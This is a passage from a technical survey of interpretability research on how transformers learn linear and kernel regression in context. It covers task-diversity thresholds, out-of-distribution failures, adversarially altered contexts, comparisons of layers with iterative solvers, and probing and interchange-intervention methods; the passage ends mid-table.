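The discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator gives the most weight to the training vectors that best fit the context. Suppose a model was trained on only two tasks, w = 0.5 and w = 2, with σ² = 0.25. On the small example, dMMSE puts nearly all its weight on w = 0.5 and predicts 1.50 at x_q = 3, while ridge regression with the same noise level and τ² = 1 predicts 2.86.

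dMMSE is the best estimator for tasks from the training set, and ridge regression is the best for new tasks, so Raventós and colleagues tested on both. Their main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences in eight dimensions, with up to 16 examples per sequence. With up to about 64 tasks, it did as well as dMMSE on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks increased, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and it did much better than dMMSE on new tasks.

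To locate the switch, they kept the tasks the same and added more training sequences. With up to about 16,000 tasks (2¹⁴), the extra training made the model more like dMMSE. With about 33,000 (2¹⁵) or more, it made the model more like ridge regression. The shift toward ridge regression is surprising because ridge regression, though better on new tasks, still has a higher training loss than dMMSE.

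They also chose test inputs to separate the two estimators. They moved gradually from one training vector to another, keeping the length at the average of the two, so that each path started and ended at a familiar task and had a new one in the middle. A model trained on 32 tasks did no better than dMMSE in the middle. With 1,024 tasks, the model was better than dMMSE but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression along the whole path.

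One possible explanation is that the model stores its training tasks only approximately. To test this, the group replaced each training vector in dMMSE with a cloud of nearby vectors, using the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified dMMSE, so approximate storage alone doesn't account for its performance.

The threshold depends on the model and the problem. For a four-layer model it was between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, and training four times as long did not change it. Making that model deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it in an eight-layer model. The threshold grew in proportion to the problem's dimension, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover all possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension.

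Later studies have found similar transitions in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes models that learn either a memorising or a generalising predictor in linear regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) uses a method from statistical physics to calculate the number of tasks at which the crossover should occur. For 24 dimensions the calculated number is about 40, and in experiments the crossover fell between 24 and 48. In that theory, the crossover also grows in proportion to the dimension. But 40 is hundreds of times smaller than the thresholds that Raventós's group found, so there is no standard number of tasks after which a model generalises.

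Comparing candidates at only one context length could also favour an account that fails at another. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four ideal predictors on sequences with varying transition statistics. A memorising predictor needs enough of the sequence to identify the task, while a generalising one suffers from noise in the statistics it estimates from the sequence. Either can have the lower loss, depending on the sequence length and the number of training tasks.

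### Directions missing from the training data

Least squares works equally well whatever directions the inputs lie in. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether the same is true of transformers. They split a 20-dimensional space into two perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces, A and B, and used 40 examples with noise-free labels. They trained a transformer on inputs from A only, then tested it on inputs from A, B and the full space.

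The model did well in A and badly in B, while least squares was equally accurate in both. When Hill and colleagues blended the two components of each input, the model's error rose gradually as the share from B increased. They argue that earlier tests, such as the orthant test by Garg and colleagues, missed this weakness because those tests changed the relation between the context and the query rather than between training and test data.

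The result rules out least squares on arbitrary 20-dimensional inputs, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does with inputs from A. The training loss doesn't depend on how the model's first linear map treats directions in B, so training doesn't correct that part of the map. A model could run perfect least squares on its encoded inputs and still fail in B because the encoding is wrong there. Hill's group partly addressed this objection by showing that least squares on inputs projected onto A did not reproduce the transformer's errors. But projection removes the B component, which an untrained map may not do.

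They also ran the reverse experiment, with inputs from the full space and weight vectors only from A, and found very similar results. The encoding can't explain these results, because the model was trained on inputs in every direction. However, if all the training weights lie in A, the best predictor searches only A for a solution and needs just 10 examples to find it. It therefore fails when the true weights lie in B. A model that learned this predictor would fail in the same way, so the experiment suggests that the model learned an estimator tied to the training tasks, as Raventós's models did when trained on few tasks.

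Hill and colleagues also report that least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer, even on familiar data, once there were enough examples to determine the weights. They take this as clear evidence that transformers do not emulate least squares. But on noise-free data, only rounding error limits least squares, so any approximate method will have a much larger error. Their ridge regression baseline was less accurate than least squares by a similar margin. The gap shows that the transformer's answer is approximate, but it doesn't identify the method that produced it.

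Perhaps the most practical finding is a check that could warn when an input is outside a model's working range, even if the correct answer is unknown. For each prompt, the group computed the directions in which the residual stream vectors just before the output varied most across positions. The first two directions were almost the same for all familiar prompts. The group fitted a region meant to contain 95% of familiar prompts, and it contained 94% of new prompts from A but only 19% of those from B. For a model trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%. Prompts that matched the usual directions more closely also had lower errors, although this correlation doesn't establish that the change in directions causes the errors.

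### Larger labels and higher precision

Multiplying every label by 10 tests all five candidates in the table at once, because it multiplies each candidate's prediction by 10 and therefore its squared error by 100. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 examples in five dimensions, then multiplied the true weights, and so the labels, by 10. The model's squared error grew by a factor of about 10⁸, so at that scale it wasn't behaving like least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent or either of the averaging methods.

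The inputs had the same spread as before, so gradient descent with the same learning rate still converged to high precision. Liu and colleagues call this property numerical generality: the same procedure works on a broad range of problems, whatever their source. They also ask whether a model reaches machine precision, the limit set by rounding, which is a mean squared error of around 10⁻¹⁴ for the 32-bit numbers they used.

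Adding layers to the transformers at first reduced the error faster than extra steps of gradient descent would have, but the gains soon faded. The error differed little between 32 and 64 layers, and in the deepest models it stalled at around 10⁻⁸, almost a million times higher than gradient descent's. If each layer carried out one more step of a method that converges, the error should have kept falling until it reached the rounding limit.

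Part of the problem may be multiplication, which gradient descent uses repeatedly. Liu's group proved that one softmax head can't square its inputs exactly for all values. They also trained small transformers on each operation separately. Two layers were enough to copy numbers or apply a linear map with an error of about 10⁻⁸, but even with eight layers, the error for multiplication was no lower than 10⁻⁶. A transformer that has learned to approximate products of ordinary-sized numbers could easily get them wrong for numbers 10 times larger. That would explain the failure on large labels, but the group did not trace the regression model's errors to multiplication.

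The training procedure also limits precision. Liu and colleagues tried architectures that use only additions and multiplications and can represent gradient descent precisely. With ordinary training, the models' precision stalled at around 10⁻⁵. A model with a suitable architecture can therefore still be inaccurate because training left its weights slightly off, so poor precision alone is weak evidence about which algorithm the model uses.

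The group did better by reducing the noise in training and teaching the network single steps of gradient descent. Repeating the learned step brought the error down to about 10⁻¹³, and its error on larger labels was about 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. Networks can therefore learn a procedure that works far outside their training data. But the researchers had supplied the procedure's intermediate results as training targets, and they had not managed to train a network to find gradient descent from the final answers alone.

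### Inputs built to mislead one algorithm

One can also search for inputs that make one algorithm give a particular wrong answer, rather than choosing a shift by hand, and check whether they have the same effect on another algorithm. In the small example, changing the second label from 2 to 9.5 makes the gradient step predict 6, the intended wrong answer, at x_q = 3. With the same altered context, the other four algorithms are also badly wrong, but none predicts 6. Least squares predicts 12, ridge regression 10, Nadaraya-Watson 7.95 and nearest neighbour 9.5.

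In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to models trained on 20-dimensional regression with 40 examples. They proved that changing one example can force a trained linear-attention layer, which takes a single gradient step, to produce any chosen output. When they gave the same altered contexts to standard transformers of various depths, the errors increased but the predictions did not match the chosen output, so these models were evidently not taking a single gradient step.

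They then altered the inputs of three context examples to mislead either the transformer or least squares into predicting a chosen target, and measured the gap between the two methods' predictions. The gap grew as the target moved further from the correct answer. It was much smaller when they set out to mislead least squares than when they set out to mislead the transformer. Some transformers stayed fairly close to least squares on the inputs meant to mislead least squares, and others did not.

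We would expect this asymmetry if the transformers approximate least squares imperfectly. An attack on least squares finds contexts where least squares gives a strange answer, and a good approximation would give a similar one. An attack on the transformer can exploit any flaw in the approximation that least squares doesn't share. Anwar and colleagues likewise conclude that transformers probably have weaknesses beyond those of least squares.

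As a control, Anwar's group trained several copies of each model from different random starting weights. Attacks transferred well between copies with three or six layers, but increasingly badly between larger ones, even though the copies were similarly accurate on ordinary data. If an attack on one large transformer often fails on another copy, then the attack's failure on least squares isn't strong evidence that the transformer uses a different algorithm. The larger copies may have learned different algorithms, or they may compute the same one with different weights and different small errors. The group says it can't distinguish these possibilities with its method.

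Their experiments with adversarial training, in which the model trains on altered contexts, are easier to interpret. Models trained with three altered examples also resisted attacks that changed seven. Least squares can't resist such attacks, because each label contributes to the prediction in proportion to the label's size, so these models must do something different on altered contexts. When the training attacks changed inputs and not labels, accuracy on ordinary data was almost as good as before. Models can therefore be nearly indistinguishable on familiar data but behave very differently on other data.

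### Stating the range of a claim

One possible reply to all these failures is that the models do run least squares, but only over the range they were trained on. This is reasonable, since ordinary software has limits too. A program that uses 32-bit numbers can multiply, even though it cannot multiply 10³⁰ by 10³⁰. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, points out that an in-context learner, unlike an ordinary learning algorithm, can be the solution to an optimisation problem over a distribution of prompts. Inputs outside that distribution don't affect the solution, so there is little reason to expect the model to handle all of them.

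The reply can be used to defend almost any account. Any function that agrees with least squares on some inputs can be described as least squares restricted to those inputs, but choosing the range to fit the successes after seeing the results explains nothing. We can work out the limits of 32-bit arithmetic in advance from the way computers store numbers, and an account of a transformer should ideally let us predict the transformer's limits too. For example, if approximate multiplication causes the failure on large labels, one could measure the size at which a model's products become inaccurate and use it to predict the scale at which its regression fails.

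A limited range also makes proper testing within that range more important. Rare inputs from the training distribution are especially useful. For example, when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, some contexts have a very large condition number, and gradient descent is then much slower than a direct solution.

Anyone who claims that a model matches least squares should therefore state the distribution and scale of the inputs and weights, any directions missing from the training data, the noise level, the context lengths and the number of training tasks. For the model that Garg's group trained, the claim would not cover inputs three times the usual size.

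The claim also needs to state a tolerance and how much the rival algorithms differ on the same inputs. A mean squared difference of 0.01 from least squares is good evidence against a rival that differs from least squares by 0.5, but no evidence against one that differs by 0.01.

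## Comparing layers with the steps of iterative solvers

Gradient descent, Newton's method and conjugate gradient all converge to the least-squares solution, but at different speeds. If each layer carries out a fixed number of solver steps, a prediction from a middle layer should resemble the solver's answer partway through its run.

### A prediction from every layer

Intermediate layers don't output predictions, so researchers have to extract predictions from them. For each layer of a frozen, trained model, Fu and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which is a linear map from the residual stream at the query's position to the label. The twelve layers gave twelve sets of predictions, which they compared with a solver's predictions after each step.

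The main measure, similarity of errors, is the cosine between two methods' lists of signed errors, averaged over many sequences. A layer's best-matching step is the solver step whose errors are most similar to the layer's. If the best-matching step grows in proportion to depth, the model and the solver converge at the same rate. If it doubles with every layer, the model converges exponentially faster than the solver.

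A high similarity can be uninformative. Two methods that always predict zero make identical errors and score 1, although neither has learned anything. In the first layer of Fu's main model, the similarity with one step of Newton's method was 0.92, but the weight vectors inferred from the two sets of predictions had a cosine of 0.00. In the last layers, every solver that has converged matches the model about equally well, so only the layers in between can help distinguish the candidate solvers.

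### The case for Newton's method

Fu's group used the same set-up as Garg's: 12 layers, 20 dimensions and up to 40 noise-free examples. Their preferred candidate, Iterative Newton, improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM,

and predicts with w = MXᵀy. To invert the number 4 starting from M = 0.1, it produces 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.250, without ever dividing.

The table gives the best-matching steps from the group's heatmaps, with the similarity in brackets.

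| Layer | Iterative Newton | Gradient descent | Conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.870) | 1 (0.937) |
| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 50 (0.831) | 2 (0.923) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 50 (0.905) | 4 (0.930) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 50 (0.946) | 7 (0.957) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 200 (0.974) | 12–18 (0.982) |
| 8 | 16–19 (0.988) | 400–1,000 (0.982) | 24–34 (0.990) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 900 or more (0.986) | 37 or more (0.994) |

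The Newton column rises by about three steps per layer. Gradient descent needs hundreds of steps to match a single layer, so a model that took one plain gradient step per layer could not have produced these predictions. The linear trend between layers and Newton steps also appeared in models with one head per layer and in regression with noisy labels.

Fu and colleagues found the same result on data that vary much more in some directions than in others. They drew inputs with a condition number of 100 and chose new directions of large and small variance for every sequence. The model's final layers still matched about 21 Newton steps, as they had on ordinary data, while gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge. A preconditioner fixed during training could not have helped much, because the directions it would need to correct changed with every sequence.

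They also ran a control with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time. A probe on the first of its ten layers predicted as well as the full network. Fitting probes therefore doesn't automatically produce the layer-to-layer improvement seen in the transformer.

The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. From layer 3 on, conjugate gradient matches the model at least as closely as Newton's method. The evidence against conjugate gradient is that its best-matching step roughly doubles with each layer at first, instead of rising steadily. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient would finish a 20-dimensional problem within 20 steps, so its later matches are hard to interpret. The gradient-descent heatmap includes only step 1 and multiples of 50, which may explain the low similarities in layers 3 to 5. In layer 8, the similarity with gradient descent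 is 0.982 at both 400 and 1,000 steps, so the best-matching step there depends on differences too small to see at three decimals.

For BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, the number of steps that matched a layer also grew in proportion to the layer's depth. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

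### Newton's method as gradient descent with doubling

Newton's method and gradient descent are closer relatives than their names suggest. Let R = I − αS, where α is the step size (η/n in the earlier notation). Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches after t steps

w_t = α(I + R + R² + … + R^(t−1))Xᵀy.

Suppose Newton's method starts from M₀ = αI. Its first estimate is αXᵀy, which is one gradient step. If M_k contains the first 2^k terms of the sum, then SM_k = I − R^(2^k), and the next update is

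M_(k+1) = M_k(2I − SM_k) = M_k(I + R^(2^k)).

This multiplication doubles the number of terms. Newton's step k therefore gives exactly the same weights as gradient descent's step 2^k.

In a direction where each gradient step leaves 0.9 of the error, Newton's method starts with a residual of 0.9 and squares it at every step, which gives 0.81, 0.656, 0.430 and 0.185. Gradient descent reaches the same values after 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

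Fu's group started Newton's method from a multiple of S instead. The doubling still occurs, but it speeds up a slower gradient method whose steps multiply the error by I − αS². If the step sizes are set to remove the largest eigenvalue's error in one step, a direction with a tenth of that eigenvalue keeps 0.99 of its error per step, compared with 0.9 under ordinary gradient descent. Newton's method then needs about three extra steps to make up the difference. Smaller eigenvalues require more extra steps, so the Newton and gradient-descent columns in the table need not differ by an exact power of two.

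More than one procedure could produce steady progress equivalent to three Newton steps per layer. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods in which one step raises the residual to the power n, with Newton's method as the case n = 2. Three Newton steps reduce a residual of 0.9 to 0.430, and so does one step with n = 8. If a layer multiplies the number of equivalent gradient steps by eight, we can't tell from its predictions alone whether it squared the residual three times or did something else with the same result.

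Giannou's group also noticed that trained transformers seem to outperform Newton's method in the early layers. They suggest that higher-order methods are a better comparison for those layers, because they need fewer steps to get through the slow initial phase that takes up most of Newton's running time.

Accelerated gradient methods are candidates too. In GD++, each layer changes the inputs that the next layer uses, so the highest power of S in those inputs can go 0, 1, 4, 13, 40 over successive layers, while plain gradient descent adds one power per step. Fu and colleagues cite lower bounds showing that gradient-based methods can't converge much faster than gradient descent. Those bounds apply only to methods that use the data solely through successive gradients of one fixed problem, so they don't cover layers that change the inputs.

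In a footnote to a later version of their paper, they report that Vladymyrov and colleagues found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Iterative Newton by approximating the inverse implicitly. They count this as support for their claim because the variant converges at a second-order rate. It could equally support von Oswald's side, since the variant is built from gradient steps. Both sides can agree that the layers do not take plain gradient steps on unchanged inputs. The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the accelerated methods, which can't be resolved by comparing curves of progress by layer.

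The trained model also did not follow the group's own construction, which uses one layer per Newton step and eight more for setting up and reading out. With 12 layers, that construction would perform four Newton steps, while the trained model matched about 20.

### A solver for kernel ridge regression

The same method extends to curved functions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, asked whether a softmax transformer solves the kernel ridge system (K + λI)w = y. Richardson iteration is one of the simplest ways to solve a linear system: at every step, it adds a multiple of whatever the current solution fails to explain,

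w ← w + η(y − (K + λI)w).

Softmax attention suggests a variation. When a head's weights follow a Gaussian kernel, as in the section on kernel regression, their matrix form is D⁻¹K, where D is the diagonal matrix of K's row sums. Multiplying the whole system by D⁻¹ gives the preconditioned version,

w ← w + ηD⁻¹(y − (K + λI)w).

If the weights start at zero, the first step sets the weight of each example i to ηy_i divided by that example's row sum. Examples in crowded regions have large row sums, so they receive smaller weights.

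The small example from the first section has labels 2 and 4 at x = 1 and 2, a query at 3, and λ and the bandwidth both set to 1. Each of the two row sums is 1.61. With the step size that Yan's group uses, the prediction is 1.03 after one step, 1.12 after two and 1.16 after three, approaching the exact answer of 1.19.

The group also proved that a softmax transformer with one head per layer can approximate this procedure. Attention computes D⁻¹Kw, and the MLPs do the remaining arithmetic at each token. The solver needs the row sums to scale y, but softmax divides by them without outputting them. The construction therefore adds a dummy token with a kernel value of 1, so the attention weight on that token is k = 1/(1 + s), where s is the row sum. An MLP then approximates k/(1 − k), which equals 1/s. With a row sum of 1.61, k is 0.384 and k/(1 − k) is 0.62. Each solver step takes two blocks,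 where a block is either attention followed by an MLP or an MLP alone. Setup and readout take another five. The number of blocks needed to reduce the error to ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε).

Yan and colleagues trained a standard 12-layer model with eight heads per layer on random functions of five variables, with up to 40 noisy examples. They drew the functions from a Gaussian process, for which kernel ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance gives the best possible predictions. They then fitted a probe to each layer and compared it with four solvers: preconditioned Richardson, conjugate gradient, gradient descent, and Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent.

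Preconditioned Richardson matched the model most closely. Its errors fell smoothly, like the model's. Conjugate gradient converged faster and with oscillations, and the two gradient methods had not reached the model's accuracy after 200 steps. On inputs drawn from a sphere, preconditioned Richardson's errors were the most similar to the model's in 11 of the 12 layers. The Richardson step that best matched each layer increased almost linearly with depth (R² = 0.976).

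That R² comes from nine points, since the fit leaves out layer 1 as a warm-up and layers 11 and 12 as saturated. If the best-matching step grew as the square of the layer number, a linear fit over the same nine layers would have an R² of 0.966, and if it doubled with every layer, the R² would be 0.68. The result is therefore good evidence against doubling, but it can hardly distinguish steady progress from moderate acceleration. With 24 layers, the linear trend was clear mainly in the earlier ones.

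### Which gradient descent did the study exclude?

Yan and colleagues conclude that the model is better described as solving a linear system than as performing gradient descent on a loss. But whether these descriptions differ depends on the definition of gradient descent.

The loss for kernel ridge regression can be written in terms of the function f itself:

½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + ½λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is the norm that belongs to the kernel and is larger for rougher functions. If we measure distances between functions with this norm, the gradient of the loss is another function,

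Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) K(x_i, ·) + λf.

Now write f as a weighted sum of kernels, f = Σ_i w_i K(x_i, ·). The value of f at x_i is the i-th entry of Kw, so a step against the gradient changes the weights by

w ← w − η((K + λI)w − y).

Gradient descent on the loss in function space takes the same steps as solving the linear system by Richardson iteration without a preconditioner.

Yan's group compared the model with a different gradient descent, which treats the loss as an ordinary function of the weight vector. Its update is

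w ← w − ηK((K + λI)w − y).

The extra K makes descent on the weights far slower. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of K is 20 and λ is 0.0025, the value that matches the group's noise level. In a direction with eigenvalue 1, functional gradient descent halves the error in 14 steps, while descent on the weights takes 277. The group tested descent on the weights with a budget of 200 steps, so it was unlikely to keep up. Its failure isn't evidence against functional gradient descent, which the group did not include among its four solvers.

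The difference between functional gradient descent and the winning solver is the division by row sums. This division matters little within any one context on the sphere, where the group obtained the R² of 0.976. With 40 random points on a sphere in five dimensions and a bandwidth of 1, the row sums average about 17, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. All the weights are therefore divided by nearly the same number, which the step size can absorb. Functional gradient descent with a suitable step size should track the model's layers almost as well.

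The row sums grow with the number of examples, so dividing by them keeps the steps a sensible size in both short and long contexts. Dragutinović and colleagues described this context-adaptive learning rate for a single layer. The group's other inputs are better suited to testing whether the model also corrects for crowding within a context. For points spread uniformly over a cube, the expected row sum at the centre is nearly five times that at a corner. Running both solvers on such inputs would show whether the preconditioner is needed, but the published comparisons do not include that test.

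### Removing the softmax and changing the kernel

Yan's group also trained models with linear attention. Some of these showed a linear trend with one solver or another, but no single solver tracked the layers on all three kinds of input. The group takes this as a sign that the normalisation in softmax is crucial. However, linear attention also lacks the exponential, which a head needs to produce the Gaussian kernel directly. A test of the normalisation alone would keep the exponential and remove only the division.

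In another test, they kept the softmax but drew the training functions using an arc-cosine kernel instead. Preconditioned Richardson now had the highest similarity in only 7 of 12 layers, and R² fell to 0.93. This fits their account, since softmax provides a row-normalised Gaussian kernel, which no longer matches the task. But the same solver still came first in more than half the layers on a task where the proposed mechanism has no obvious way to work, so a count like 11 out of 12 should be judged against a comparison like this one.

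### Changing the noise after training

The study's most informative experiment uses no probes. Yan and colleagues trained a model on labels with a noise level of 0.05, then tested its final predictions at nine noise levels between 0.001 and 1. The best predictor would adjust its ridge penalty λ to match the noise, while a solver with λ built into its weights would keep the training value, 0.05² = 0.0025.

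The table gives errors relative to those of the best predictor, for the model and for exact kernel ridge regression with the training penalty.

| Test noise | Model (sphere) | Fixed penalty (sphere) | Model (cube) | Fixed penalty (cube) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.58 | 1.55 | 1.66 |
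| 1 | 4.30 | 5.59 | 2.90 | 3.37 |

The model does not adapt its penalty. At a noise level of 1, its error on the sphere is more than four times the best possible, and the error grows in much the same way as that of ridge regression with the old penalty. This output match is stronger evidence for the account than a match on familiar data, because the account predicted how the model would fail at noise levels absent from its training data.

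The test doesn't identify the solver, though, because conjugate gradient or either version of gradient descent would show the same pattern with the penalty fixed at 0.0025. Learning to estimate the noise also wouldn't lower the training loss of a model trained at a single noise level. Training on a range of noise levels would show whether the fixed penalty comes from the architecture or just from the training data.

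Yan's group attributes the remaining differences to the model's limited depth. A solver that stops early leaves its weights too small, which hurts when the labels are clean and helps when they are very noisy. As this predicts, the model does worse than the fixed penalty at low noise and better at high noise, but so would a fully converged solver with a penalty somewhat above 0.0025. To separate the two explanations, one could fit the penalty that best reproduces the model's predictions and check whether the stopped solver still fits better.

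If the model does stop early, each of its 12 layers must make as much progress as several solver steps. For long contexts on the sphere, a rough calculation suggests that each preconditioned step reduces the error in a function's linear part by about 19% and in its quadratic part by about 3%. After 12 steps, about 70% of the quadratic part would still be missing, which is hard to reconcile with the model's error being only 15% above the best possible at the training noise level. Like Fu's model, this one gets further than the construction that is supposed to explain it, which could fit only three steps into 12 blocks.

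### What probes and short lists can hide

A separately fitted probe is trained to predict the label as accurately as possible from the layer's contents, so it may do some of the solver's computation itself. Suppose the residual stream holds the predictions of plain gradient descent after one step and after two, with 0.9 and 0.81 of the error left in some direction. A probe that computes ten times the second prediction minus nine times the first has an error of 10 × 0.81 − 9 × 0.9 = 0. The solver would appear to have converged, although the layer contains only two ordinary gradient steps. A fixed probe can cancel error this way when the eigenvalues are similar from one context to the next, as they are in long contexts with inputs of equal variance. Fu's tests with random directions only partly prevent this, because they changed the directions for each sequence but kept the variances the same.

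A linear probe can also miss what a layer has computed. If the stream at the query holds the correct weights w and the input x_q in separate coordinates, the probe cannot compute w·x_q, because that requires multiplying them.

In the Newton construction by Fu's group, the labels stay at their own positions until the inverse is complete. The construction by Yan's group stores the solver's weights at the example tokens, and an MLP clears the query's slot after every step. A probe at the query would therefore find no usable prediction in either network until the last few layers, where the error would suddenly drop. The trained models instead improve gradually at the query position, so they don't store their intermediate results the way these constructions do. The gradient-descent construction by von Oswald and colleagues would produce gradual improvement, because it updates the query's label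 slot in every layer.

Researchers can avoid probes by training separate models with different numbers of layers, as Giannou and colleagues did for linear regression. However, a four-layer model may have learned a different procedure from the one used by the first four layers of a 12-layer model.

Even with perfect probes, the closest match depends on which algorithms are compared, as in the comparisons by Akyürek and colleagues. Yan's list lacked functional gradient descent. Fu's list was longer but had no GD++ or higher-order method. Fu's comparison also used best-matching steps, which let each solver run at whatever speed gave the closest match.

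For linear regression, one can compare solvers without choosing a list of them. After any number of steps, gradient descent, Newton's method and GD++ with fixed settings all leave a fraction of the error in each eigenvector direction of S that depends only on the corresponding eigenvalue. To measure this fraction in a trained model, one can infer a weight vector from a layer's predictions and compare it with the true weights along each eigenvector. Plotting the fraction against the eigenvalue gives a curve that can be checked against each solver's. If one step of gradient descent leaves 0.9 of the error in one direction and 0.8 in another, eight steps leave 0.43 and 0.17. A layer that leaves 0.43 in both is therefore not running plain gradient descent for any number of steps. It isn't running Newton's method from a multiple of the identity either, because that gives the same curve as gradient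 descent after some number of steps. Conjugate gradient chooses its steps according to the labels, so its curve would change if the labels changed and the inputs did not.

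## Probing for an algorithm's intermediate quantities and changing them

Comparing a solver with a model layer by layer uses only the predictions that can be read from each layer. To show that the model's steps match the algorithm's, a researcher has to recover the algorithm's intermediate quantity from the activations, then change it and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

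Neither test can replace the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the tokens for image patches containing objects affected the predicted count, although a linear probe could read the count from those tokens only weakly. In the final layers, the probe read the count accurately from the same tokens, but changing them did not affect the answer, apparently because attention had stopped passing information from them to the token that the model answers from.

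### Reading the weight vector

Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on four-dimensional linear regression for Xᵀy and the least-squares weight vector. Xᵀy is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and both gradient descent and ridge regression need it. They trained a separate probe for every layer, quantity and number of examples. Each probe takes a weighted average of the activations across positions, using learned weights that are the same for every input, and passes the average through a linear map or a small MLP.

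The probes could read neither Xᵀy nor the weight vector at the input layer. Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12, the order in which a solver would compute them. With up to four examples, the probes read mainly from the position of the latest label. The MLP probes did better than the linear ones for both quantities, so the model apparently stores them less directly than the group's constructions do.

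As a control, the group trained a second transformer on data with the same weight vector, all ones, in every context. This model can ignore the examples and add up the coordinates of the query. On ordinary contexts, the probes had significantly higher error on this model than on the main one, so their success on the main model wasn't due to the probes' flexibility alone.

A harder control would be a network that brings each input together with its label but never multiplies them. With a single example, an MLP probe could do the multiplication itself. With more examples, this becomes difficult because the probe receives only an average over positions. For instance, labels 2 and 4 at x = 1 and 2 give Xᵀy = 10, but swapping the labels gives 8, although the average input and average label stay the same. The results for longer contexts are therefore better evidence that the model computes Xᵀy.

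The probes don't identify the solver, since every least-squares solver ends at the same weight vector. The researchers called the evidence preliminary and did not change either quantity to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

### Swapping an intermediate value

An interchange intervention copies an internal state from the run on one input, the source, into the run on another, the base. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, measure how closely a model follows an algorithm by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base-source pairs for which the same intervention gives the same output in the model and in the algorithm.

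Suppose a model estimates a slope from the context and multiplies it by the query. The base context has slope 2 and query 3, and the source context has slope 5 and query 10.

| State taken from the source run | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Slope | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Query | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| Finished prediction | 50 |

If a researcher swaps activations that should encode the slope and the model outputs 50, those activations contained the finished prediction. The queries must differ for this test to work, because if both were 3, swapping the slope and swapping the prediction would each give 15.

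The slope may be spread over many coordinates of the residual stream. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the activations back.

Geiger's group illustrates the accuracy measure with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One hidden unit should represent each input, but each also picks up a little of the other:

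h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. On the input (true, false), h₁ is 0.45, and on (false, true), h₂ is 0.5. If we copy h₁ from the first run into the second, both units should represent "true", but their sum is 0.95 and the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the accuracy is 81.25%.

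That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the correct answer is "false" for 24 of the 32 swaps and a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. All six failures are among the eight swaps that should give "true". *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. An accuracy therefore means little without a description of the pairs and the score of a trivial baseline.

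### Language models on hidden Markov models

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from Cornell University, makes the most thorough use of both tests on pretrained language models. It studies how these models predict sequences generated by hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and each state produces a visible symbol with some randomness.

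Suppose a source of letters has two states, A and B. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and produces that state's letter with probability 0.8. The best predictor tracks a belief, which is the probability of each state given all the letters so far. Starting from even odds, the belief in state A is 92% after the letters AA, and the next letter is A with probability 70%. After BA, the belief in state A is 58%, and the next letter is A with probability 54%. A bigram predictor uses only the last letter, so it gives A a probability of 64% in both cases.

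Dai and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models were given only strings of up to 4,096 symbols and had no extra training. The 75 settings all had four hidden states and combined five levels of randomness in the state changes, five levels of randomness in the symbols, and three alphabet sizes (two, four or eight symbols).

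In most settings, the models' predictions approached those of an oracle that knows the true probabilities. The Qwen models did so most consistently, while the OLMo models got worse in long contexts. Oddly, most models failed to continue a string that repeated a single symbol.

The group compared the models with four classes of algorithm that learn from the context.

| Candidate algorithm | Method | Accuracy as the context grows |
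|---|---|---|
| Linear n-gram | Adds up separate contributions from the last n symbols | Rises gradually, like the language models' |
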